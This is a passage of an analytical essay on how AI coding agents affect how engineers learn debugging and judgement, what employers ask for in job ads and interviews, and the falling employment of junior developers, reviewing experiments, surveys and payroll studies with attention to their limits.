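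Human decisions could still be a large bottleneck even if the pace of work has doubled. If people's part of the work takes as long as it did before, a doubled pace means only that this part used to take at most half the total time. A tenfold increase would lower that limit to a tenth, making it much harder to argue that human decisions were holding back the work.

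## How engineers learn judgement when AI writes the code

Checking an agent's work takes skills that engineers used to pick up by writing and debugging code. A reviewer who asks what `should_email` does for a customer with no earlier reminder has probably seen a program crash on a missing date. If agents write the code and fix the crashes, people entering the profession may never get that experience.

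### Skills that fade without use

Decades before generative AI, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automated what they could and left people to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. Taking over usually requires unusual actions, so operators need to be more skilled than average, but automation has taken away the practice that would have kept them skilled.

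Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and that they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing whether the action worked. They therefore retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

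Software is often more forgiving than an industrial plant, because an engineer can restore the previous version of a program and investigate later, while a plant operator may have only minutes to act. But Bainbridge's point about feedback applies strongly to software. A programmer who forgets a case may see an error within seconds, while a reviewer who overlooks the same case may not find out for months, if ever. Reviewing is also practice, but it teaches less if nobody tells the reviewer what they missed.

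### A trial with an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on working programmers, from a randomized experiment run through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Most of the 52 participants were professional or freelance developers, and more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

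Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible. Afterwards, without AI, participants took a 14-question quiz on Trio's concepts, reading code and debugging.

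The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. By either measure, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and appeared at every level of experience.

The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). But the trial probably understates the time AI saved. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, and recordings showed the others struggling with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints to the main trial so that it would test knowledge of Trio, and these hints removed some of AI's advantage. Four of the 26 people without AI also ran out of time on the second task,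 while everyone with AI finished. However, some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant.

Debugging skill suffered most and code reading least, probably because people without AI had more to debug. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors taught people how Trio works. For example, a programmer has to put `await` before calls to certain functions, and if it is missing, Python warns that the function never ran. Someone who has tracked down the cause of that warning understands the rule better than someone whose code worked the first time. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from AI use.

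Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How participants used AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
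| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Weighted by group size, the first three groups averaged 69% and the last three 33%. The first three took about 23 minutes on average and the last three about 24, so the people who learned more were not slower. The first three groups' average was close to that of the people who had no AI, which suggests that good habits prevented a loss of learning but did not increase it.

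The comparison between groups with different usage patterns is weaker evidence than the main result. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who had AI, but participants chose how to use it, so *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) treats that comparison as only descriptive. People who ask about concepts may learn more whatever tool they use. Typing out the AI's code by hand made no notable difference compared with pasting it, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code.

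The trial lasted about an hour and covered one library, and participants took the quiz immediately afterwards. They received a flat $150 and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm, because agents require even less of the user. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues supports this expectation, since students who used an agent understood their own code much less well than those who used a limited chatbot. Even the agent users who accepted changes one file at a time scored below the chatbot group's average. But the experiment measured only understanding of a single program, and someone can forget a program while keeping the skills they used to write it.

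### Experiments with students

Several classroom and laboratory experiments have found that students do better work with AI but do not learn more. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science undergraduates in Sydney three short programming problems in C. Some could use ChatGPT and the rest ordinary web search. Among the 55 students in the analysis, the ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code and the web search group 69%. But the ChatGPT group scored lower on questions about the work, with 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later.

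The gap hardly changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster. Some questions were about details of the students' own solutions. Students who had written more of the code would remember those details better, whether or not they had become better programmers.

In a classroom experiment, *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), two groups of students took turns using ChatGPT, and whichever group had it wrote better C code and finished sooner. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes a study that compared students who had no AI, an AI tutor that gave hints without the answer, or a general-purpose model. Both AI groups did better on the exercise and felt less frustrated than the group without AI, but neither learned more. Withholding the answer was apparently not enough to help the tutor's students learn more.

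The measured effect of studying with AI depends heavily on whether students can use it in the final test. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* combined ten studies of learning, with 1,069 participants. When students could use AI in the test, those who had studied with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. When nobody could use AI in the test, the difference was −0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24. The studies came out between 2023 and 2025 and mostly used OpenAI's models, so they provide little evidence about AI agents.

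An average close to zero is also evidence against the more alarming claims. If AI usually damaged learning as much as it did in the Trio trial, the average should have been clearly negative. Many of these studies followed courses for several weeks, when students had time to make up for what they skipped and an exam to prepare for, whereas someone learning a library on the job may have neither.

AI may also make people give up sooner, which would matter for debugging. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an assistant that already had the answers. After the researchers removed the assistant without warning, people who had used it did worse on the next three problems and were less persistent. But losing help unexpectedly could discourage anyone for a few minutes, and the experiment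 did not test whether the effect lasts.

### When AI helps people learn

AI can speed up learning when people ask it to explain things. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were free to use AI, mostly ChatGPT, scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

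The gains varied with how students used AI. About 61% of the AI users worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and their advantage on the test lasted. The 9% who had it do the work submitted much better essays at first, but their advantage was gone a week later when they had to write alone. As in the Trio trial, students chose their own approach, so these comparisons do not prove that one approach caused more learning. AI users were also more likely to break the rules of the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted doing so cuts the estimated gain by almost half.

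Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning in various subjects and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The average for programming falls within this range only when it includes studies that allowed AI in the test. Without those studies, the confidence interval for programming is wide enough that programming may still be no different from other subjects.

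There are still two reasons to expect AI to help less with learning to debug. First, Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and paid them according to their performance, while Shen and Tamkin asked for speed. An engineer with a deadline is usually closer to the position of Shen and Tamkin's participants. Second, students with AI in the essay experiment spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, which is a good way to learn facts about gene editing, but people learn to debug largely by debugging, and AI takes over that work.

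People who already know a field may also learn more from AI than beginners do. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. If software is similar, engineers who already have some judgement will learn more from AI than those still trying to acquire judgement.

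### More breadth and fewer questions for colleagues

Many engineers who use agents at work report both effects. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. Staff could take on work outside their speciality. One engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers. Respondents estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it.

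Some feared they were losing depth in exchange. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads some irrelevant documents and code, but builds a mental model of the system along the way. Claude often goes straight to the fault, so the engineer may not build that model. Debugging was also the most common daily use of Claude, reported by 55% of respondents, and the skill that suffered most in the Trio trial. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that relying on it may weaken.

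Some engineers were not worried. One admitted that their skills were fading but expected to recover them if necessary. Another thought that people who feared getting rusty were assuming that programming would go back to how it was before AI. Both may be right about writing code by hand, but their argument is weaker for checking code, because a reviewer whose skills have faded may not notice the faults that would show they need practice. It also doesn't apply to people who never had the skills. One senior engineer could recognise a good answer after years of programming "the hard way", and thought that a junior would need deliberate effort to keep improving.

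Mentoring was changing too. One employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that juniors asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their team worked together. Juniors may lose most when they don't know what to ask. A colleague who hears a question about the shop's hourly price refresh might mention that it also affects reminder emails. The colleague also learns what the junior doesn't understand, which the team misses if the question goes to an AI.

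These are impressions from employees of Anthropic, which sells the tool. Their answers were not anonymous, people with strong opinions were more likely to respond, and the company did not test anyone's skills. A later survey from November, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), found a similar pattern. With AI, respondents less often stepped through code in a debugger, read documentation or talked problems through with colleagues. They found and fixed bugs about as often as without it, but got less practice at finding them themselves.

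### What students think will matter

Students' expectations could affect which skills they bother to practise. Rani, Cenko and Cruz Castro (2026), in *Perceived Importance of Cognitive Skills Among Computing Students*, asked 17 undergraduates at the University of Florida to rate 11 cognitive skills from 1 to 10 for their importance to computing professionals. The students rated each skill for the present, for 2015 and for a future with more AI. Some of the average ratings were:

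| Skill | 2015 | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 9.52 | 9.29 | 6.52 |
| Abstract thinking | 9.11 | 9.23 | 6.47 |
| Working memory | 8.00 | 6.47 | 5.47 |
| Critical thinking | 9.29 | 9.11 | 8.35 |
| Decision making | 8.17 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Creativity | 8.23 | 7.11 | 8.29 |
| Metacognition | 7.58 | 7.00 | 8.05 |

According to the paper's abstract, students expect all 11 skills to become less important, but in its table of results the ratings for metacognition and creativity rise from the present to the future and end slightly above their 2015 levels. The differences for creativity, critical thinking and decision making are not statistically significant. The difference for metacognition is barely significant (p = 0.04), and with 11 skills tested, one result that weak could easily be chance.

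The students expected problem solving to become much less important, but they disagreed widely about the future, and 17 people at one university cannot represent computing students in general. The survey also measures students' expectations, not what employers demand or the work requires. The students expected decisions to matter as much as ever, but engineers have usually learned to make good decisions by solving problems. The survey is useful mainly as a warning that, if many students think this way, they may skip the practice they will later need.

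### Gates, planted bugs and practice without AI

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if managers dismissed that idea, practise on a simulator. Similarly, some engineers at Anthropic occasionally solve a problem themselves even when they know Claude could do it. None of these studies tested how much such practice is enough.

A different remedy is to let people use AI but make them explain its code. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested this with an "Explanation Gate" in a code editor that had an AI assistant. Whenever the AI inserted two or more lines at once, a window blocked the change until the user explained why the code worked. A second AI model scored the explanation from 1 to 5. A user who scored below 3 got guiding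 questions and had to try again.

The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding courses. One group worked without AI, one with unrestricted AI, and one with AI and the gate. The two AI groups built equally good programs. All the participants then had 30 minutes to do maintenance work without AI. In the unrestricted AI group 77% failed, compared with 39% in the gate group. If the groups were the same size, that is about 20 people compared with 10.

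This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, because the gate didn't lower the quality of the first program and it helped people when they worked without AI. But it comes from one experiment in a single two-hour session, and people may have understood a particular program better without becoming better at debugging. The gate would also be hard to use with an agent that writes hundreds of lines at a time. Engineers would probably turn it off, or have another AI write the explanations.

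Teachers can also give students faulty code on purpose. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students repaired AI-written programs that contained deliberate bugs, and many said they had practised reading, tracing and fixing code. About 64% agreed that they understood their own code better than AI-written code. Students' own reflections are weak evidence of learning, but the exercise trains the skill that suffered most in the Trio trial and quickly shows students what they missed. Companies could also plant bugs in practice reviews. They should keep these out of real work, since Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system whose designers make it fail artificially.

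A less demanding approach is to teach people to ask better questions. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a randomized trial in a university programming course where brief instruction led students to write prompts that focused more on learning. Better prompts should help if the pattern in the Trio trial is causal, but there is still little evidence that it is. The students in the Sydney and Florida studies would also have to want to learn when they could get a finished answer with one message.

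### Who pays for the practice

Companies have traditionally trained junior engineers through an informal apprenticeship. A junior fixes small bugs, a senior reviews the fixes, and the junior gradually gets larger tasks. AI agents are good at fixing small bugs, so this arrangement now costs more than it did, and employers are already hiring fewer juniors.

The delegation model gives a rough estimate of how much extra time practising by hand takes. In the earlier example, a novice who finds 20% of defects needs 240 minutes for a task by hand and 128 with an agent, so each task done by hand takes an extra 112 minutes. Suppose that 50 such tasks, which take about 94 extra hours, raise the novice's detection rate to 60%. The better detection rate then saves 44 minutes on every task the engineer delegates, so the engineer recovers the extra time after about 126 delegated tasks, or 13 working days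 at ten tasks a day.

That favourable result depends on how often agents make mistakes. If the chance of a defect falls from 30% to 3%, practice by hand costs the company more, because the agent's code needs less repair, and better checking saves only about four minutes a task. The company then needs about 2,250 delegated tasks, or roughly a working year, to recover the cost. It may refuse to pay for the practice if it expects the engineer to leave before then. Practice on payment systems, where a missed defect is far more expensive, would still recover its cost much sooner.

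The assumption that 50 tasks would triple a novice's detection rate is invented, and none of these experiments measured the real figure. The experiments also tested recall, comprehension, debugging and maintenance, not judgement. Engineers learn judgement partly by living with the consequences of their designs, which can take years. AI could shorten this process, because a junior can have an agent build two designs and see which is easier to change. Someone still has to make the junior predict the result first and explain it afterwards. A senior engineer could do that in the time that agents save on small bugs, if the employer counts this teaching as part of the job.

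## What employers ask for in job advertisements and interviews

If judgement and other cognitive skills have become more valuable, employers should ask for them more often. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in job advertisements and interviewers' notes on candidates. Some companies have also redesigned their coding interviews, partly because AI can answer the old questions.

### Cognitive skills in 8.4 million advertisements

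Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills*, studied 8.4 million job advertisements that 596 US public companies posted up to the end of 2024. They chose companies that had mentioned generative AI in job advertisements, and identified those advertisements by searching for terms such as "ChatGPT", "GitHub Copilot" and "LLM" (large language model). The search found 34,584 advertisements, about 0.4% of the total, and more than half were for computing or mathematical jobs. Generative AI tools at the time mostly offered code completion and chat.

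Each advertisement came with a list of standardised skills from the data company Lightcast. Gulati and colleagues sorted these using categories that David Deming and Lisa Kahn published in 2018. The cognitive category covers problem solving, research, analytical skills, critical thinking, mathematics and statistics. The measure of demand, called skill intensity, is a percentage:

skill intensity = 100 × (skills in the category) / (all skills listed)

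An advertisement that lists 20 skills, one of them problem solving, scores 5 for cognitive skills. The average was 2.8.

The table shows two comparisons as percentages of the average intensity for each category. The middle column compares advertisements that mentioned generative AI with those that did not, adjusting for the company, the month and the number of skills listed. The last column compares changes after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Gulati and colleagues took the change in types of job where some advertisements came to mention generative AI, and subtracted the change in other types of job within the same occupation. This difference-in-differences method removes trends that affected the whole occupation.

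| Skills | Jobs mentioning generative AI, compared with others | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and software | +79% | −8.8% |
| Cognitive | +44% | No significant change |
| Project management | No consistent difference | +4.1% |
| Social | No consistent difference | −4.5% |
| Self-management | −44% | No significant change |

Employers asked for more cognitive skills in advertisements that mentioned generative AI than in other advertisements for the same type of job. If every advertisement listed 25 skills, the difference would be about one extra cognitive skill in every three advertisements. But demand for cognitive skills did not rise significantly after ChatGPT's release, so employers may have brought AI first into jobs that already needed a lot of analysis. The search terms would also have picked up some jobs building AI systems, and those jobs need more mathematics and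 statistics than most.

The second comparison could have missed a real increase. The advertisements mentioning generative AI were spread across 3,629 types of job, an average of fewer than ten each, while the average type of job in the sample had about 140 advertisements. A change that affected only the people using AI would be hard to detect among so many other advertisements.

The fall in demand for software skills fits the idea that AI reduces the need to know programming languages, but the category also includes spreadsheets and other common software. The fall in demand for social skills is consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that developers with access to Copilot worked with fewer people. The rise in demand for project management was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and the paper's averages imply a rise of 5.4%, not 4.1%.

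None of the categories include judgement, decision making or metacognition among their keywords. The study therefore did not measure whether employers wanted more of these abilities, which are the ones people most often expect to become more valuable.

### Whether employers pay more for these skills

Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues (2024), in *Complement or substitute?*, examined about 30 million job advertisements posted between 2018 and 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. They counted a job as an AI role if its advertisement listed at least one skill in artificial intelligence or machine learning. Their AI roles therefore include many jobs that involve building AI, such as data scientist, and exclude engineering jobs that involve using AI tools not mentioned in the advertisement.

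Mäkelä and colleagues used earlier research to choose seven groups of skills that they expected to complement AI and four that they expected AI to replace. Among ten million US job advertisements, those for AI roles were more likely to ask for five of the seven: analytical thinking, technical proficiency, resilience, teamwork and "self-efficiency". They found no significant effect for the other two, ethics and digital literacy. An advertisement that lists more skills is more likely to include one from any given group, so the number of skills listed could explain some of this association unless the comparison adjusts for it.

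The paper starts from the assumption that these skills complement AI, so finding them in AI roles does not prove that their value rises as AI improves. Pay is a better test. The paper's abstract describes "meaningful wage premiums", but the analysis detected a premium for only one of the seven groups. AI roles that asked for resilience advertised salaries about 5% higher than AI roles that didn't. Analytical thinking may carry a premium too small or variable to detect, but these data do not show that employers paid more for it.

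Companies with more AI roles also asked for more of the skills that complement AI in their other jobs. In the United States, they asked for fewer of the skills that AI might replace, mainly because they mentioned customer service less. That decline did not appear in the other countries. Mäkelä and colleagues acknowledge that companies with many AI roles may always have wanted a different mix of skills. They expected the largest effects in management, finance, sales and office work, because generative AI may change job requirements less for people who already developed AI. Like Gulati and colleagues, they give no separate results for software engineers.

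### Human attention at Anthropic

More direct evidence about engineers comes from a single company, Anthropic, which published a study of its own workforce in October 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, combines employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards with 17 in-depth interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an account on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents.

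By August, agents under employees' direct control ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Engineers were committing code about five times as fast as six months earlier. To isolate the agents' effect, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet done so, and found that adopters' output rose significantly. They also compared agent-written and hand-written code by the same person, in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found that similar shares of each were deleted or reversed within 90 days.

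Code that survives for 90 days offers some reassurance about quality, though it can survive because nobody has noticed its faults. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study at length and includes the study's cautions that engineers did not adopt the tools at random and that "more code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact".

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). The study also estimates that, at 250 words a minute, reading everything their agents wrote in a week would take marketing staff 12 hours, finance staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424 (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). An engineer who spent a 40-hour week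 only reading would get through about 9% of what their agents wrote that week.

These figures are weaker evidence of a bottleneck than they look. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits overnight for an answer may delay nothing important, and much of what agents write, such as records of the commands they ran, may not need to be read. To show that employees' attention limits what the company achieves, Wilmers and colleagues would have to find out whether it achieved more when employees had more attention available.

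Employees have responded by doing more meta-work, the study's term for tasks such as writing specifications for groups of agents, having one agent review another and building tools to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. Its share of working time could be quite different, because sessions vary in length and employees also work without Claude, but some coverage, including Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), treats the figure as 22% of employees' time.

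Calendars give a better measure of time spent in meetings. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Company growth and more hiring outside engineering explain some of the increase, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who manage nobody. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more discussion. If so, agents may increase the need for social skills, although demand for them seemed to be falling in the earlier advertisements.

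### Fewer juniors and more notes about judgement

Juniors made up 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner points out that these figures are shares rather than headcounts. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and its technical hiring continued to grow. If the number of technical hires had also tripled, the company would have hired as many juniors as before.

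Other evidence suggests that demand for juniors did weaken. The number of advertisements for junior jobs has fallen sharply since December 2025. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI, and most managers said AI had changed the skills they wanted. One reason may apply only to performance engineers, who make programs run faster. An employee recalled that AI's improvement at this work "basically overnight changed what we were looking for".

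Wilmers and colleagues used software to classify interviewers' scorecards for several thousand employees since 2024. In technical jobs, interviewers wrote more and more about autonomy and judgement, and relatively less about technical domain expertise and implementation. The share of assessments that mentioned skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15%. One hiring manager expected models to remain better in some fields than others, and wanted people who could move between fields as the models' strengths changed.

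Technical domain expertise here seems to mean strong knowledge of a speciality within engineering, so its decline does not contradict Anthropic's earlier finding that people who understand the problem get more from coding agents.

Hochstein's explanation is that managers now give agents the well-defined tasks that juniors used to do, but don't yet trust them with work that needs a senior engineer's judgement or independence. That fits both trends, but the fall in junior hiring could also have changed the scorecards without any change in standards, because interviewers have more reason to discuss judgement with senior candidates. If they mentioned it for 60% of senior hires and 30% of junior ones, for example, a fall in juniors from 27% to 9% of hires would raise the overall share of scorecards mentioning judgement from 52% to 57%. Comparing candidates for the same level of job would help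 separate the two explanations.

Anthropic has also become famous and well funded, which may have attracted experienced engineers who might not have applied two years earlier. It might have hired them even if AI had not improved.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the findings. Bot Mutiny summarises criticism that outside researchers gave the *Guardian* as the company prepared to go public. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the report took the view of a company seeking investment, and noted that no outside auditor had assessed it. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it shortsighted to hire fewer beginners while moving development work to AI.

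According to the report, none of Anthropic's measures for its staff, such as share ownership and moving people into new roles, directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. This admission is unflattering, but Anthropic still has a conflict of interest because it sells coding agents and benefits when customers believe that agents can do junior engineers' work. The changes in hiring are more credible than the claim that AI caused all of them.

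A month later, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, so the pattern is not confined to one AI company. As Anthropic's customers, however, they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most employers.

### Coding interviews that allow AI

The Australian design-software company Canva used to screen engineers with an interview on computer science fundamentals, in which candidates wrote code themselves. Newton explains in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* that AI tools could answer the questions correctly in seconds, and that candidates increasingly used AI in interviews, sometimes secretly. Canva then began expecting candidates for frontend, backend and machine-learning jobs to use tools such as Copilot, Cursor and Claude, a change that Slashdot covered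 in June 2025.

Canva also had to change its interview questions. It might once have asked candidates to program Conway's Game of Life, a well-known simulation with fixed rules. Now it might ask for a system to manage take-offs and landings at a busy airport. The request leaves out details that the candidate has to find out, such as how many runways the airport has and whether a plane that is low on fuel can go ahead of others. An AI tool could write a convincing program without these details.

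Interviewers assess how well candidates break down unclear requirements, decide when to use AI and make technical decisions. They also assess whether candidates can find and fix faults in AI-generated code and make it good enough for customers to use. The interviews therefore test these skills much more than recall.

Some of Canva's engineers worried that the company was replacing a rigorous test with "vibe-coding sessions". Newton replies that candidates still need technical depth and fluency in code, and that the new interview assesses computer science fundamentals in a different way. Canva dropped its old test because AI had made the answers uninformative, but it still wants candidates to have the knowledge behind them. Someone who sees algorithm questions disappear from interviews could easily conclude, wrongly, that they no longer need to study algorithms.

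In Canva's pilot, the most successful candidates asked about the requirements, gave AI well-defined parts of the task, and reviewed and debugged what it produced. Candidates with little experience of AI often struggled. Newton attributes this to poor judgement about how to guide the tools, but they may instead not have known how the tools behave. Canva now recommends that candidates practise beforehand, which should make the tools more familiar, but the interview may then partly reward preparation. Newton gives no figures for the pilot.

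Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, also runs AI-assisted coding interviews for some jobs. It evaluates how well candidates use AI to solve problems, reason through solutions and make engineering decisions. Take-home assignments must still reflect candidates' own work, and candidates should expect to answer questions about them live. The live questioning is a sensible check because people who produce code with AI can have trouble explaining it.

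Not every employer has responded to AI by testing judgement directly. *The Pulse #146* (Orosz, September 2025), drawing on accounts from 63 engineers, reported that interviewers at the largest technology companies were asking tougher questions, while startups were dropping algorithm questions and take-home assignments. The tougher questions may still test much the same abilities as easier ones.

### How stated criteria relate to hiring

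Employers may say they want a skill without using it to choose between candidates. Interviewers at Anthropic wrote more about judgement in their scorecards, but if those scorecards cover only people who became employees, they cannot show whether judgement distinguished the people hired from those rejected. Hochstein doubts that Anthropic has an explicit "judgment" interview, and suspects that interviewers infer it from the usual coding and system-design questions. The study contains no evidence that the interviews changed.

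"Judgement" is also a vague word. An interviewer who credits a candidate with good judgement might mean that the candidate chose a simple design, asked a question before starting, or reached the answer the interviewer preferred. Several interviewers could separately score the same recorded interview to test whether they mean the same thing. If their scores for judgement disagreed much more than their scores for debugging, a growing number of mentions of judgement would be weak evidence of demand for any particular ability.

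A company would also need to compare interview scores with how well people later did the job. Newton writes that Canva's new format gives strong predictive signals, but offers no data. The comparison is difficult because a company can observe the job performance only of people it hired. Most of them will have scored well, and this narrow range of scores makes an interview look less predictive than it is.

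Without such evidence, employers may use experience as a stand-in for judgement because years of work are easier to check. A junior engineer with good judgement would then have little chance to show it. If a company stops advertising junior jobs, that person never reaches the interview, even if its interviewers say they value judgement.

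## Employment of junior and senior engineers

If employers treat experience as evidence of judgement, a greater need for judgement should lead them to employ more senior engineers relative to junior ones. This is roughly what has happened in the United States, where employment of the youngest software developers has fallen sharply since late 2022 while employment of older ones has grown. It is harder to establish whether AI caused the change and whether employers are looking for judgement.

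### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers a month, at firms that appeared in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could do their tasks, as rated using GPT-4. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives.

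Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mostly because employers hired fewer of them, and there was no sign that more of them were leaving or losing exposed jobs.

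The 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, not software alone. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, reported in July 2026 that employment had fallen substantially among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown in older groups. An earlier analysis of the ADP data, summarised by the think tank AEI, found that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak.

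The number of older developers can grow even if employers don't want more of them. Suppose a company hires ten 22-year-olds a year, nobody leaves, and it has 40 developers aged 22 to 25. If it cuts hiring to five a year, four years later it will have 20 developers in that age group and 40 more who are over 25, without having hired any experienced developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that ageing does not explain the gap between more and less exposed jobs, but it could still explain part of the growth among older developers.

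ADP's clients are also larger than the average US firm, so their results may not hold for the whole economy. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth by 2024. In the government's large American Community Survey, the gap was only 2 points and could have been zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 23 and 21 points. The ADP results are therefore more credible for office work such as software than for the economy as a whole.

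### Companies that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares companies, using résumés and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to bring generative AI into its operations. The study found that junior employment fell sharply after adoption. According to AI World, junior hiring at these firms slowed from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment continued to grow. The effect was strongest for workers with mid-tier educational backgrounds.

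A technology is "seniority-biased" if it reduces demand for junior workers more than for senior ones. A strength of this study is that it follows both groups within the same company, since a bad year for the company would usually affect both. But companies choose when to adopt AI. A company that plans to reorganise around a smaller, more senior staff may advertise for an AI integrator as part of the change. Its junior hiring would then fall after adoption even if AI did little of the juniors' work.

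Evidence from Sweden is similar. ProMarket describes a study in which employers with high exposure to AI hired fewer people aged 22 to 25, while the change in departures was only about a quarter as large. Swedish rules limit dismissals and generally require employers to dismiss their newest staff first, so the small change in departures is not strong evidence that employers still needed all their staff. A study of layoffs alone could therefore miss a large fall in junior employment.

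### Young people entering exposed jobs

In March 2026, Anthropic published a study of AI's effects on the labour market that used data on what people ask Claude to do. Its measure, observed exposure, gives more weight to tasks that people hand over completely than to those where AI assists them. Computer programmers ranked first, with AI covering 75% of their tasks. Across all computer and mathematical occupations, the figure was 33%, although language models could theoretically speed up 94% of their tasks.

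The study used the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households, to compare changes in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% whose jobs had no measured exposure. It found no clear difference, although it could have detected a gap of about one percentage point. But a graduate who fails to find a first programming job has no previous occupation to report, so the survey cannot count that person as an unemployed programmer.

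Anthropic therefore also examined how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. After ChatGPT's release, the monthly rate at which they entered the most exposed occupations averaged 14% below its 2022 level, relative to the rate for unexposed occupations. This result was barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 showed no such fall. The young people who did not enter these occupations may have stayed in their existing jobs, found different ones or returned to school.

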